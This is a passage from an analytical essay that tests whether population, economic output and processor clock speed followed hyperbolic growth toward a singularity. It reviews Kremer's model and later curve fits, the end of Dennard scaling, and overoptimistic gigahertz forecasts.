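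Kremer then assumes that the growth rate of technology is gp, where g measures how inventive each person is. Together, the two assumptions give

growth rate of population = gp / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, so the yearly increase is proportional to the square of population. This is again the case r = 2, and it explains the exponent the engineers had found by fitting.

To test the prediction, Kremer took population estimates for 38 dates between one million BC and 1990 and compared the population at each date with its average growth rate until the next date. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and differences in population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. Three other sets of historical estimates gave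 slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

The slope of 0.52 implies almost the same doomsday date as the 1960 equation. At that slope, the 1960 population of three billion would grow by about 1.6 percent a year. When r is 2, the time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate, which gives 63 years and a singularity in 2023.

A close fit does not establish the mechanism, because other mechanisms lead to the same equation. Bellina and colleagues derive it by assuming that births are proportional to the number of possible pairs of people, which also grows as the square of population. This seems a much less plausible cause, because a larger population does not by itself lead each couple to have more children. Technology might also have accelerated independently of population, with population growing as a result.

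Kremer argues that technology alone did not produce the hyperbola. If it had, its own r would have to be about 4, and every doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth it certainly did not rise above 3.5 percent. Kremer concludes that r for technology alone cannot be greater than 1.

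Kremer combines the ancient record with modern growth rates to estimate, more specifically, that the speed of technological progress rises with population to the power 1.2 and with the existing level of technology to the power 0.4. If population stayed constant, r would therefore be 0.4, and technology would improve by a smaller percentage each year. The estimate implies that technology accelerated only as long as the number of inventors kept rising, which matters for any forecast that extends the historical hyperbola into the future.

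### Five separated land masses

Around 10,000 BC, the ice sheets melted and the rising sea covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the theory also predicts that the largest should have advanced fastest, because it had the most inventors.

By 1500, after Columbus had restored contact, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World came first, then the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia was third, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 chance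 that the five regions would fall into this order at random.

Population density in 1500 followed a similar pattern, with 4.85 people per square kilometer in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmania's density was close to Australia's, although Kremer notes that much more of Australia is desert.

This is better evidence of cause than the long time series, because a worldwide acceleration unrelated to population would not have favored the larger regions. But there are only five cases, and a large land mass has other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. The theory also predicts rankings much better than amounts. When Kremer chose the strength of the effect to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model gave the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density. Matching the Old World also required an effect more than six times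 as strong as the one in the worldwide data.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In its simplest form, the theory assumes that population immediately rises to whatever level technology can support. Real populations take time to grow, because people can have and raise only so many children. The delay hardly mattered while technology improved slowly. But the growth rate of technology kept rising with population, until population could no longer keep up and income per person began to rise.

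When people are poor, extra income means that more children survive, but at high incomes parents tend to have fewer children. Kremer cites several explanations, including that higher wages mean parents, especially women, give up more income to spend time raising children, and that parents invest more in education. Demographers call the shift to low death rates and low birth rates the demographic transition. It broke the link from ideas to people, because new technology now raised incomes without increasing the population.

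In this account, hyperbolic growth brought about its own end. Food shortages did not cause the slowdown in population growth after 1970, and Kremer stresses that no war, epidemic or tyranny explains it either. The theory would have predicted that growth must eventually slow, but not when.

How technology grows afterwards depends on the exponents. With Kremer's estimates of 1.2 and 0.4, technology's growth rate is eventually twice the population's. If population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent, and if population stops growing, technological growth gradually falls towards zero.

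### A singularity that means a slowdown

Forty years after the doomsday article, Johansen and Sornette argued that population still followed a hyperbola despite the slowdown. They first fitted population data from year 0 to 1998 and got a singularity in 2078. They then added waves that shorten as the singularity approaches, a pattern common in physical systems close to a breaking point, and got 2056. When they repeated the fit with a few data points added or removed, most results fell within 10 years of 2052. Fitting only the data up to 1970 gave a clearly different result.

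Such dates depend heavily on choices about the fit. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that a direct fit has many solutions that match the data almost equally well, and in their charts, curves with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all reproduce the acceleration. They consider it remarkable that their fit to the Dow Jones index of American share prices gave a date of 2053. But the same fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and it first closed above 40,000 in 2024.

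Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity they predicted. They took the peak as a sign that the singularity was close and compared humanity to a coin spinning on a table. The coin wobbles faster and faster, and in the equation for its motion the wobble speed goes to infinity, but friction stops a real coin just before that. Because 80 years is only 4 percent of a two-thousand-year scale, they regarded the slowdown as the beginning of the change that the singularity marks.

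The equation cannot hold all the way to its final date, so growth must fall below the curve before then. But this reading makes the theory hard to test, because faster growth would confirm the hyperbola and slower growth would confirm that the transition had begun. A logistic curve or the demographic transition would explain the 1970 peak equally well, without a singularity in 2052.

Korotayev concludes more simply that the acceleration is over. A plain hyperbola ending in 2027 matches population estimates from 1000 to 1970 very closely, but since the early 1970s the curve has looked more and more logistic. Korotayev finds a similar turning point for world output in 1973 and expects technology to slow down too. In an interview with IQ.HSE, the magazine of a Moscow university, he said that the number of truly important patents had fallen since the 1950s and 1960s. He expected another burst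 of innovation in the 2030s, weaker than the mid-twentieth-century one. A final "singularity" around 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years, would mark a further slowdown.

The population figures strongly support the first part of this argument. Extending it to technology assumes that progress will remain tied to the number of people. That was reasonable for every earlier century, but it would fail if something other than people began to do research.

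### The dates that earlier observers would have found

If world population had followed one hyperbola for thousands of years, people in different centuries should have been able to calculate roughly the same date for the singularity. According to the 1960 article, with data from their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

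In a study that first appeared in 2024, Bellina and colleagues use these examples to argue that the date depends heavily on the last observation. They misread 300 and 30 years as the distance to the predicted date rather than the margin of error. Their own calculations are better evidence for the argument. Population data from 1000 to 2020 give a singularity in 2084, and data on world output up to 2018 give one in 2048. The population date has a statistical margin of only 0.6 years, yet it is 57 years later than the date in the 1960 article. The margin measures only how precisely the data determine the date if the curve is right.

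A rougher calculation covers a longer period. On a hyperbola with an r of 2, a population that has just doubled will become infinite in the same time it took to double, so any two estimates are enough to calculate that date. The next table shows the dates calculated from pairs of estimates in Kremer's data, with the 2020 figure added.

| Dates of the two estimates | Population (millions) | Implied singularity |
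|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC and 3000 BC | 7 and 14 | 2000 BC |
| 1000 BC and 500 BC | 50 and 100 | about AD 1 |
| 800 and 1000 | 220 and 265 | 1978 |
| 1000 and 1100 | 265 and 320 | 1582 |
| 1400 and 1500 | 350 and 425 | 1967 |
| 1700 and 1800 | 610 and 900 | 2010 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 900 and 1,625 | 2024 |
| 1900 and 1960 | 1,625 and 3,019 | 2030 |
| 1990 and 2020 | 5,333 and 7,790 | 2085 |

Fitting many estimates would give steadier singularity dates than fitting two, but the pattern is clear enough. Between 1700 and 1960, the implied dates stay within 20 years of each other, as they would for a real hyperbola. Before 1700 they are scattered over millennia, and after 1990 they move further into the future.

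In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) claims much more regularity for world output. He writes that an economist in ancient Egypt, ancient Rome or Victorian England would always have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. His evidence is a chart on which the economy's doubling time falls in a nearly straight line until about 1960. But the chart plots time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so only someone who already knew the date to count back from could have drawn it. An Egyptian economist in 3000 BC would have had to choose that date, and 2000 BC would have been a natural choice given the population figures in the table.

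### One hyperbola or a few jumps

Bellina and colleagues describe world output by a steeper hyperbola, in which output rises roughly as the square of population and has an r of 1.5. For most of history, however, nobody measured output. Johansen and Sornette used a series by the economist Bradford DeLong, who estimated much of the missing income data from the growth rate of population. A hyperbola in such a series partly reflects the hyperbola in population, so it is not a fully independent test.

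The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Johansen and Sornette summarize, showed in 2000 that a sum of three exponentials also fits the same series. He identified the exponentials with hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In his account, the growth rate is steady while one way of life dominates and jumps when another takes over. He also found that a hyperbola ending in 2050 fitted the series reasonably well, with wobbles at the transitions.

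If growth were hyperbolic, it should have kept accelerating after 1970, and its failure to do so needs an explanation such as the demographic transition, whereas a long period of steady growth is normal if growth comes in separate modes. Hanson thought the next jump to a new mode might lead to an economy that doubles in a matter of days. But two past jumps provide little evidence about the timing or size of a third.

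The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in the 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the ancient data are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps. Population estimates for a single date show how uncertain the data are. For the year 1, Kremer's table gives 170 million people and the 1960 equation gives 95 million, while Johansen and Sornette cite about 300 million for two thousand years ago.

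Even if Kremer's figures are accurate, the early ones do not follow his line. The last column of this table shows how fast population would have grown between the same starting and final populations on a hyperbola with his slope of 0.52.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year | On Kremer's hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 4 to 7 | 0.009% | 0.003% |
| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 7 to 170 | 0.080% | 0.012% |
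| AD 1 to 1650 | 170 to 545 | 0.071% | 0.15% |
| 1650 to 1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.33% | 0.36% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 0.62% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.90% | 2.07% |

From 1650 on, the hyperbola fits to within about 10 percent. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, the actual growth rate was more than six times what the hyperbola predicts, and over the next sixteen centuries it was only half. Growth was no faster after AD 1 than before it, although there were many times more people. Rather than following a hyperbola, the growth rate seems to have jumped after farming spread, stayed level for a long time, and begun rising again around 1650.

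In defense, Kremer argues that bad luck could explain part of the slow growth in the Middle Ages, since the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people and the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 to 86 million. But bad luck cannot explain why growth was so fast before AD 1. Kremer also argues that errors in the early data matter little because early growth rates were tiny, so the errors in them are tiny too. But this also means that the ancient estimates hardly affect the fitted line. Growth rates of 0.08 percent and 0.01 percent are both close to zero on a scale that reaches 2 percent, although the difference between them is enormous for a hyperbola.

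Alexander, who credits the idea to Paul Christiano, sees even the Industrial Revolution as part of a single smooth curve. In his view, total output stayed on its old path, but growth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. He admits that this conclusion depends on judging heavily transformed charts by eye. British output fits a hyperbola only from about 1650 to 1850, a period too short to rule out a jump.

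The researcher David Roodman tried to account for luck in a model of world output that he published with the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. In the model, growth depends on the current level of output and on random shocks. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and a lucky century speeds it up. The same starting point can therefore lead to many histories, so the model gives a range of singularity dates with a probability for each. When Roodman fitted it to output since 10,000 BC, the median date was 2047.

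Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicts. Including random shocks is a clear improvement on fitting a smooth curve, because it allows for some departures from the trend. But the model still assumes that one law has governed output for twelve thousand years, and it relies on the same ancient estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. It is much more useful for working out what a hyperbolic law would imply than as evidence for one.

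The evidence for acceleration itself is much stronger. On any of the early estimates, growth rates of about 2 percent are recent, and a population that had grown that fast since the year 1 would have passed any possible limit long ago. From 1650 to about 1970, the growth rate also rose roughly in proportion to population. But the data fall well short of supporting the claim that the same hyperbola held for ten thousand or a million years.

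### Machines in place of people

Alexander suggests that AI could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. He dates the break to 1961, which is too early for population, since the world still had more people than the 1960 equation predicted until the 1990s. But his explanation is close to Kremer's. In the old economy, more output meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Industrial growth instead produces more machines, and as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". More spending on education adds some researchers, but it cannot multiply them the way population growth did.

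If AI systems could do research, more output would pay for more of them, and they would produce more ideas and so raise output further. Neither of the limits that ended the old loop would apply, because building a machine does not take twenty years, as raising a person does, and a rich society has no obvious reason to build fewer machines. Alexander thinks hyperbolic growth could then resume, even if the machines were not much smarter than people, and continue until it hit another bottleneck.

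One of Johansen and Sornette's models describes a loop of this kind, although they did not have AI in mind. In it, population is constant, and the speed of progress depends on the level of technology raised to one power and on the stock of capital, such as machines, raised to another. If people invest a constant share of output in more capital, the model has a singularity whenever the two powers add up to more than 1, even if neither is above 1.

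With Kremer's estimate of 0.4 for technology, the power for capital would have to be above 0.6. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, capital would take on the power of 1.2 that Kremer estimated for people, and the two powers would sum to 1.6. If AI systems could do only part of the work, the fixed number of people would limit the rest, and the power for capital could be far below 0.6. We can't tell from the old hyperbola which is right, because people did all the research while it lasted.

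## Processor clock speed from kilohertz to gigahertz

Clock speed is far better documented than ancient population or output, because manufacturers have published a figure for nearly every microprocessor since the first in 1971. The fastest chips passed one megahertz in 1974 and one gigahertz in 2000, a thousandfold rise in 26 years. In the 26 years since, the top speed has risen only about sixfold.

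### Clock cycles and the megahertz myth

A processor computes by switching transistors on and off. A clock circuit sends regular pulses, and at each pulse the other circuits take in new values and start to work on them. Their signals need a moment to settle at 0 or 1, and if the next pulse comes too soon, the result is wrong. The interval between two pulses, called a clock cycle, lasts a millionth of a second at 1 MHz and a billionth at 1 GHz.

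Engineers can shorten the clock cycle by using faster transistors. They can also divide the work into smaller steps, so that a signal passes through fewer transistors in each cycle. This second technique, called pipelining, works like an assembly line. Each instruction takes more cycles, but the processor works on many instructions at once. A long pipeline wastes time whenever the processor mispredicts which instructions come next, because the processor then has to empty and refill it.

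A processor with a higher clock speed does not always do more work per second. Suppose processor A runs at 2 GHz and completes one instruction every two cycles, while processor B runs at 1 GHz and completes two instructions per cycle. A completes 1 billion instructions a second and B completes 2 billion, so B is twice as fast even though its clock speed is half that of A.

The belief that a higher clock speed always makes a computer faster is called the megahertz myth. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at 4.77 MHz, almost five times the clock speed of the Apple II. But an instruction to load a number took at least four cycles on the IBM and only two on the Apple, so the IBM executed it at most 2.4 times as fast. In July 2001, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, showed an 867 MHz Macintosh finishing a task in 45 seconds, while a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 computer took 82 seconds. Apple had chosen the task,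 but the Macintosh could not have won on any task if clock speed alone determined performance.

Even within one design, performance rises less than clock speed. Intel (2000) reported that its 1 GHz Pentium III scored 410 on a standard test of integer arithmetic, against 355 for the 800 MHz version. The clock speed was 25 percent higher, but the score was only 15 percent higher. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB* (2012), attribute such gaps partly to main memory, which has sped up only slowly, so a faster processor spends more of its cycles waiting for data.

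### From one megahertz to 6.2 gigahertz

The first single-chip microprocessor, the Intel 4004, came out in November 1971. Danowitz and colleagues report that it ran at up to 740 kHz, while lecture slides by Intel (2003) give 108 kHz. The next table covers only single-chip microprocessors, and its growth rates start from 1 MHz, so this discrepancy doesn't affect them.

| Milestone | First chip to reach it | Date | Time since last milestone | Growth per year |
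|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | Intel 8080, at 2 MHz | 1974 | – | – |
| 10 MHz | chips of the Intel 80286's generation | about 1982 | about 8 years | 33% |
| 100 MHz | Hewlett-Packard PA-7100 and DEC Alpha 21064 | 1992 | about 10 years | 26% |
| 1 GHz | AMD Athlon | March 2000 | about 8 years | 33% |
| 10 GHz | none so far | – | more than 26 years | under 9% |

The date for 10 MHz is the least certain. *GigaHertz Intel Processors* (Kopp, 2000) gives speeds of around 10 MHz for the 80286 and 10 to 25 MHz for its successor, but several companies were selling chips near 10 MHz in the early 1980s. A date of 1980 would mean the first two tenfold steps took 6 and 12 years, while 1984 would mean they took 10 and 8. The total time from 1 MHz to 1 GHz is more certain. It was 26 years, which means clock speed grew 30 percent a year and doubled every 2.6 years.

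Intel's PC chips reached 100 MHz only in the mid-1990s, two or three years after the workstation chips in the table, so for PC buyers the last tenfold step took five or six years, a growth rate of around 50 percent a year. This may be why the milestones seemed to come faster and faster.

The early milestones fall much earlier if mainframes and supercomputers are included. The UNIVAC I, a room-sized computer of 1951, had a clock speed of 2.25 MHz. The Control Data 6600 supercomputer reached 10 MHz in 1964, and the Cray X-MP passed 100 MHz in 1982. No large machine reached a gigahertz ahead of microprocessors by a comparable margin. For all computers, the three tenfold steps therefore took about 13, 18 and 18 years, which is growth of 19, 14 and 14 percent a year. Microprocessors grew faster partly because they started far behind the large machines and caught up.

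After the first gigahertz, the top speed developed as follows:

| Year | Chip | Top clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Intel Pentium 4 | 2 GHz |
| 2002 | Intel Pentium 4 | just over 3 GHz |
| 2007 | IBM POWER6 | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | IBM z196 | 5.2 GHz |
| 2012 | IBM zEC12 | 5.5 GHz |
| 2022 | Intel Core i9-13900K | 5.8 GHz |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz |

Clock speed grew about 50 percent a year until late 2002, then 6 percent a year until 2012, and has grown about 1 percent a year since. Even that 1 percent overstates recent growth, because the 6.2 GHz that Intel (2024) advertised is a peak speed. Danowitz and colleagues note that modern processors often reach their peak speeds only while most of their cores (the separate processing units on the chip) are idle.

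The 2024 chip still appears to hold the record. Intel's new desktop chips for 2026 peak at 5.5 GHz, according to Club386's *Intel announces its “fastest gaming desktop processors ever”*. Intel added four cores to each chip instead, for a total of up to 24. The next generation of desktop chips from both Intel and AMD has slipped to 2027, according to leaks in Notebookcheck's *Zen 6 is done*.

### The race of March 2000

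Intel and its much smaller rival AMD were competing when the first gigahertz chips arrived. On 23 February 1999, Intel showed more than 1,500 developers a Pentium III running a PowerPoint presentation while a speed meter climbed past 1 GHz (Intel, 1999). The chip needed special cooling, and Intel expected to sell processors at that speed in 2000.

A year later, rumors spread that AMD would announce a 1 GHz version of its Athlon processor at the end of March. Diefendorff (2000), in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair*, reports that Intel responded by bringing its announcement forward several months, to 8 March. AMD then brought its own forward to 6 March, beating Intel by two days. Diefendorff suspected that neither company would have announced so soon without the other.

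AMD promised to ship hundreds of thousands of chips at 900 MHz and above in the second quarter, many of them at 1 GHz. Intel had only limited quantities and planned high volumes for the third quarter. The Tom's Hardware article *PC processors entered the Gigahertz era today in the year 2000* calls Intel's release a "paper launch" and says supply problems lasted for months.

Both chips, the Pentium III and the Athlon, were essentially existing 800 MHz models running at a higher voltage. Although their clock speeds were the same, the Pentium III outperformed the Athlon on nearly every common PC test, partly because AMD had to slow down the Athlon's external cache, a small store of frequently used data, relative to the processor.

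Diefendorff thought the milestone had received far more attention than it deserved, since 1,000 MHz differs from other frequencies only in its number of digits. Most PC software ran well at 600 MHz. But customers judged processors by clock speed, so manufacturers pursued it and sacrificed other qualities. Intel's next design, the Pentium 4, would do less work per cycle to reach more cycles per second, so some of the later rise in clock speed came from sacrificing the performance it was supposed to measure.

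The rivalry had little effect on the long-run growth rate. If the first gigahertz chip had come half a year later, growth over the last tenfold step would have been 31 percent a year instead of 33. Diefendorff put the recent growth of PC clock speeds at 60 percent a year, expected this to continue for at least a couple of years, and predicted a 2 GHz chip in about 18 months. Intel introduced one on 27 August 2001 (Grevstad 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*), almost exactly on time.

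### Why heat stopped the rise

Transistors use energy when they switch, and this energy becomes heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the electric charge that the circuits store per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, uses this formula to explain how shrinking transistors allowed decades of rapid progress.

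In March 2000, AMD raised the Athlon's clock speed from 850 MHz to 1 GHz without shrinking its transistors. The clock speed rose by a factor of 1.18, and the voltage rose from 1.7 to 1.8 volts, which raised V² by a factor of 1.12. Power is proportional to clock speed times V², so typical power rose by a factor of 1.32, from 45 watts to almost 60.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how to raise clock speeds without increasing the heat from each square millimeter of a chip. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 times the old value, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Smaller transistors also hold less charge and switch faster, which allows a clock speed 1.4 times as high. Because the voltage is lower, each transistor uses half as much power even at the higher speed, so the heat per square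 millimeter stays the same. Under this method, called Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips was denser and faster.

Real chips followed the recipe only loosely. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011), part of a roadmap the world's chip industry drew up to coordinate its plans, gives the typical changes per generation before the slowdown. The last row of this table follows from the others if each transistor still switches in the same share of cycles.

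| Change per generation | Dennard's recipe | Actual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 0.85 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 |

Clock speed doubled because faster transistors and longer pipelines each raised it by a factor of about 1.4. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had a two-stage pipeline, and a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that with faster transistors alone, processors would have run at only about 500 MHz in 2012.

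Pipelining could raise clock speeds only so far. Engineers measure a clock cycle in gate delays, each the time a standard simple circuit takes to switch. According to the 2011 roadmap, a cycle lasted about 32 gate delays in the chip generation of around 1999 and 24 to 26 in the next one. A usable clock pulse needs at least 6 to 8 gate delays, and passing a result from one pipeline stage to the next takes 2 or 3. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, put the practical limit at 14 to 16 gate delays per cycle. Had cycles kept shortening at the earlier pace, they would have fallen below that limit within two generations.

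Heat was the more serious obstacle. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, transistors shrank 16-fold in each dimension, the voltage fell to a quarter and the clock speed rose 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that these changes should have increased heat per unit area 200-fold. The actual increase was 32-fold, because designers had learned to save power, for instance by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. By about 2005, these savings had stopped growing.

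Lowering the voltage further would have helped, but leakage prevented it. A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold. If only the supply voltage falls, the transistor slows down, so engineers had to lower the threshold too. But no transistor switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises steeply as the threshold falls. In the device plans Kahng presented, the threshold for fast processors was to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007, and leakage was to rise a hundredfold. Current also leaked through the layer insulating the transistor's control electrode. In Intel's experimental transistors, this layer was only three atoms thick.

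Dennard scaling failed once the voltage could hardly fall any further. If engineers shrink transistors to 0.7 times their size at a constant voltage and raise the clock speed by a factor of 1.4, heat per unit area doubles with each generation, even if the pipeline stays the same. The costs of packaging and cooling kept the maximum power of a processor at about 120 watts.

The change is visible in the chips of 2004 to 2006. New manufacturing processes had normally raised clock speeds soon after they were introduced. But TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* notes that the 90-nanometer process took so long to do this that manufacturers kept releasing faster chips made with the older 130-nanometer process. The Pentium 4 line stalled just below 4 GHz. In 2006, Intel replaced it with the Core 2, which matched its performance at a little over half the clock speed.

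Transistors kept getting faster, so switching speed was not what limited processor clock speeds. Notebookcheck's *Intel Core i9-14900KF reaches 9.2Ghz setting a new CPU frequency world record* reports that a hobbyist ran an Intel processor at 9.2 GHz by cooling it with liquid helium. That is about 50 percent above the highest speed at which Intel sells any chip, but still below 10 GHz.

Manufacturers used the growing number of transistors to put several cores on each chip. By the power formula, two cores that each run at half the clock speed and half the voltage of a single core together use 2 × ½ × (½)², or a quarter, of its power. They can do the same total work if the software can divide it between them. In practice the voltage could not fall that far, and many programs contain steps that must run one after another, which extra cores do not speed up.

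### What forecasters expected

Kopp wrote in April 2000 that the idea of a gigahertz processor within a decade would have been laughable ten years earlier, because the industry was then struggling to get past 50 MHz. This progress gave engineers good reason to be bold, and forecasters over the next two years assumed that clock speeds would keep rising.

In June 2001, Intel (2001) announced experimental transistors that would allow processors to approach 20 GHz in about 2007. That December, an Intel research director spoke of 20 to 25 GHz by 2007 with no increase in power, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001). According to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002), Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, predicted in March 2002 that a typical desktop computer would run at 30 GHz by 2010 and a handheld one at 5 GHz. He also said that the Pentium 4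 design could reach 10 GHz.

The next table compares these targets with the industry roadmap. Its 1999 figure comes from Design & Reuse (2001) and its 2001 figures from Kahng.

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast speed | Fastest chip that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 GHz | just under 4 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| Intel, June 2001 | 2007 | nearly 20 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
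| Intel, December 2001 | 2007 | 20–25 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.2 GHz |
| Intel, March 2002 | 2010 | 30 GHz | 5.2 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 5.5 GHz |

Intel was right about the transistors but wrong to assume that faster transistors would continue to mean a faster clock. It had promised to bring its 45-nanometer process into production in about 2007, and in January of that year it presented working prototypes (Intel, 2007). But it used the new transistors in processors with two or four cores, which still ran at around 3 GHz.

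In November 2001, Intel announced a new transistor structure meant to reduce power consumption and heat, which it described as barriers that the industry had only recently begun to identify (Intel 2001). Kahng, presenting the roadmap, warned that clock speeds could no longer double with each generation and that leakage would be a particular problem from 2007 on.

The same presentation contained a scenario without design innovation, in which clock speed would double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from the scenario's 0.6 GHz in 1999, this gives about 6 GHz in 2016, close to the actual 5.5 GHz. This pessimistic scenario was far more accurate than the official forecast, even though designers kept innovating. They focused on saving power and doing more work per cycle.

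Later editions of the roadmap were more cautious but still too optimistic. They took 4.7 GHz in 2007 as a new starting point and limited growth to at most 25 percent per generation. Three generations at that limit would have brought clock speeds above 9 GHz.

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of microprocessor clock speed on a logarithmic scale. According to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, only the values for 1976 to 1999 came from a study of actual computers. The values for 2001 to 2016 came from the 2002 update of the industry roadmap, so the chart was largely a forecast for more than a third of the period it covers. The roadmap's 2001 edition, which this update revised, included a forecast of 5.2 GHz for 2005, but no processor on sale that year reached that speed.

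The roadmap's forecast was not hyperbolic. In the 2001 edition, the projected growth rate falls from 33 percent a year between 2001 and 2004 to 14 percent between 2013 and 2016, so the forecast curve bends downward on a logarithmic plot. The curve for actual clock speeds bent much earlier and more sharply.

In 2012, the economist John Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* republished an old review of Kurzweil's book, which had assumed that chip speed doubles every two years. In the first comment, the computer scientist John Mashey objected that this had not been true for a decade. Intel had reached about 3 GHz around 2002, and five doublings by 2012 would have multiplied that by 32. "We are not at 3 * 2^5 = 96GHz or anything like that," Mashey wrote, adding that a current Intel Core i7 reached 3.7 GHz and most ran slower. Extended to 2026, the same calculation gives about 12,000 GHz, roughly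 2,000 times the speed of the fastest chip Intel has sold.

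## What the megahertz and gigahertz milestones can prove

Nobody seems to have published the clock-speed argument for hyperbolic progress in full. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Processors passed one speed barrier after another at shrinking intervals.
2. Shrinking intervals mean that the growth rate was rising.
3. A rising growth rate means that clock speed was following a hyperbola.
4. Technology as a whole grows in the same way as clock speed.
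5. The trend will continue, so technology is heading for a singularity.

The journalist Michael Malone came close to this argument about the number of transistors on a chip. In *What will tech come up with next*, Malone (2014) called it a mistake to rely on the straight line that Moore's law makes on logarithmic paper, because it hides the real curve. He wrote that this curve turned "nearly straight up, heading toward infinity" in about 2005, when chips reached a billion transistors. But he also describes a doubling every couple of years throughout, which is plain exponential growth. On a linear scale ending in 2014, such a curve appears to bend sharply upward around 2007, close to the turn Malone saw.

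Malone adds that under Moore's law, technology now advances more each year than in all the time since Silicon Valley began. With a doubling every two years, it takes two years to add as much as all the earlier years together, and this was as true in 1970 as in 2014.

### Steps of 100 megahertz

The megahertz and gigahertz milestones cannot show that the time between milestones was shrinking, because they mark only one interval, the 26 years from 1974 to 2000. Microprocessors have no earlier kilohertz milestone, since the first one already ran at more than 100 kHz. The impression that progress was speeding up must come from the round numbers in between, such as 200, 300 and 400 MHz.

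Those steps get shorter, but they would on almost any rising curve. The next table shows how long each step would take on three curves that all take two years to go from 100 to 200 MHz. On the quadratic curve, clock speed is proportional to the square of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

| Step | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 MHz | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
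| 200 to 300 MHz | 18 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 400 to 500 MHz | 14 months | 7.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 900 to 1,000 MHz | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 16 days |

On the exponential curve, the last 100 MHz take under four months, although the growth rate never changes. Going from 900 to 1,000 MHz is a rise of only 11 percent, compared with a doubling from 100 to 200. Equal steps take less time whenever the yearly gain in megahertz increases, and it can increase even while the growth rate falls, as on the quadratic curve. Shrinking intervals between equal steps therefore don't prove that the growth rate is rising.

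The pattern also repeats at every scale. If clock speed doubles every two years, the step from 1 to 2 MHz takes two years and the step from 9 to 10 MHz takes under four months.

A similar ambiguity affects one of Kurzweil's series of intervals. According to Bess, in *Appendix L*, Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's achievements would take twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. Further advances would then take fourteen years and seven. Bess treats these advances as doublings and objects that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If they are doublings and each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 28 years, and the singularity falls in 2028.

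But if each advance adds the same amount of progress, an exponential fits the intervals equally well. When the pace of progress doubles every ten years, equal amounts of progress take about 14, 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Whether intervals of 14 and 7 years indicate a hyperbola depends on how much progress each one contains.

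Lists of historical milestones can also look hyperbolic even if events came at a steady pace. By the Weber–Fechner law of perception, people judge a difference relative to the size of what they are comparing, so they may list fewer important events from the more distant past. Korotayev accepts that this can happen but thinks real acceleration explains most of the pattern in the best-known lists. Clock-speed records largely avoid the problem because manufacturers announced each chip on a known date.

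### Tenfold steps

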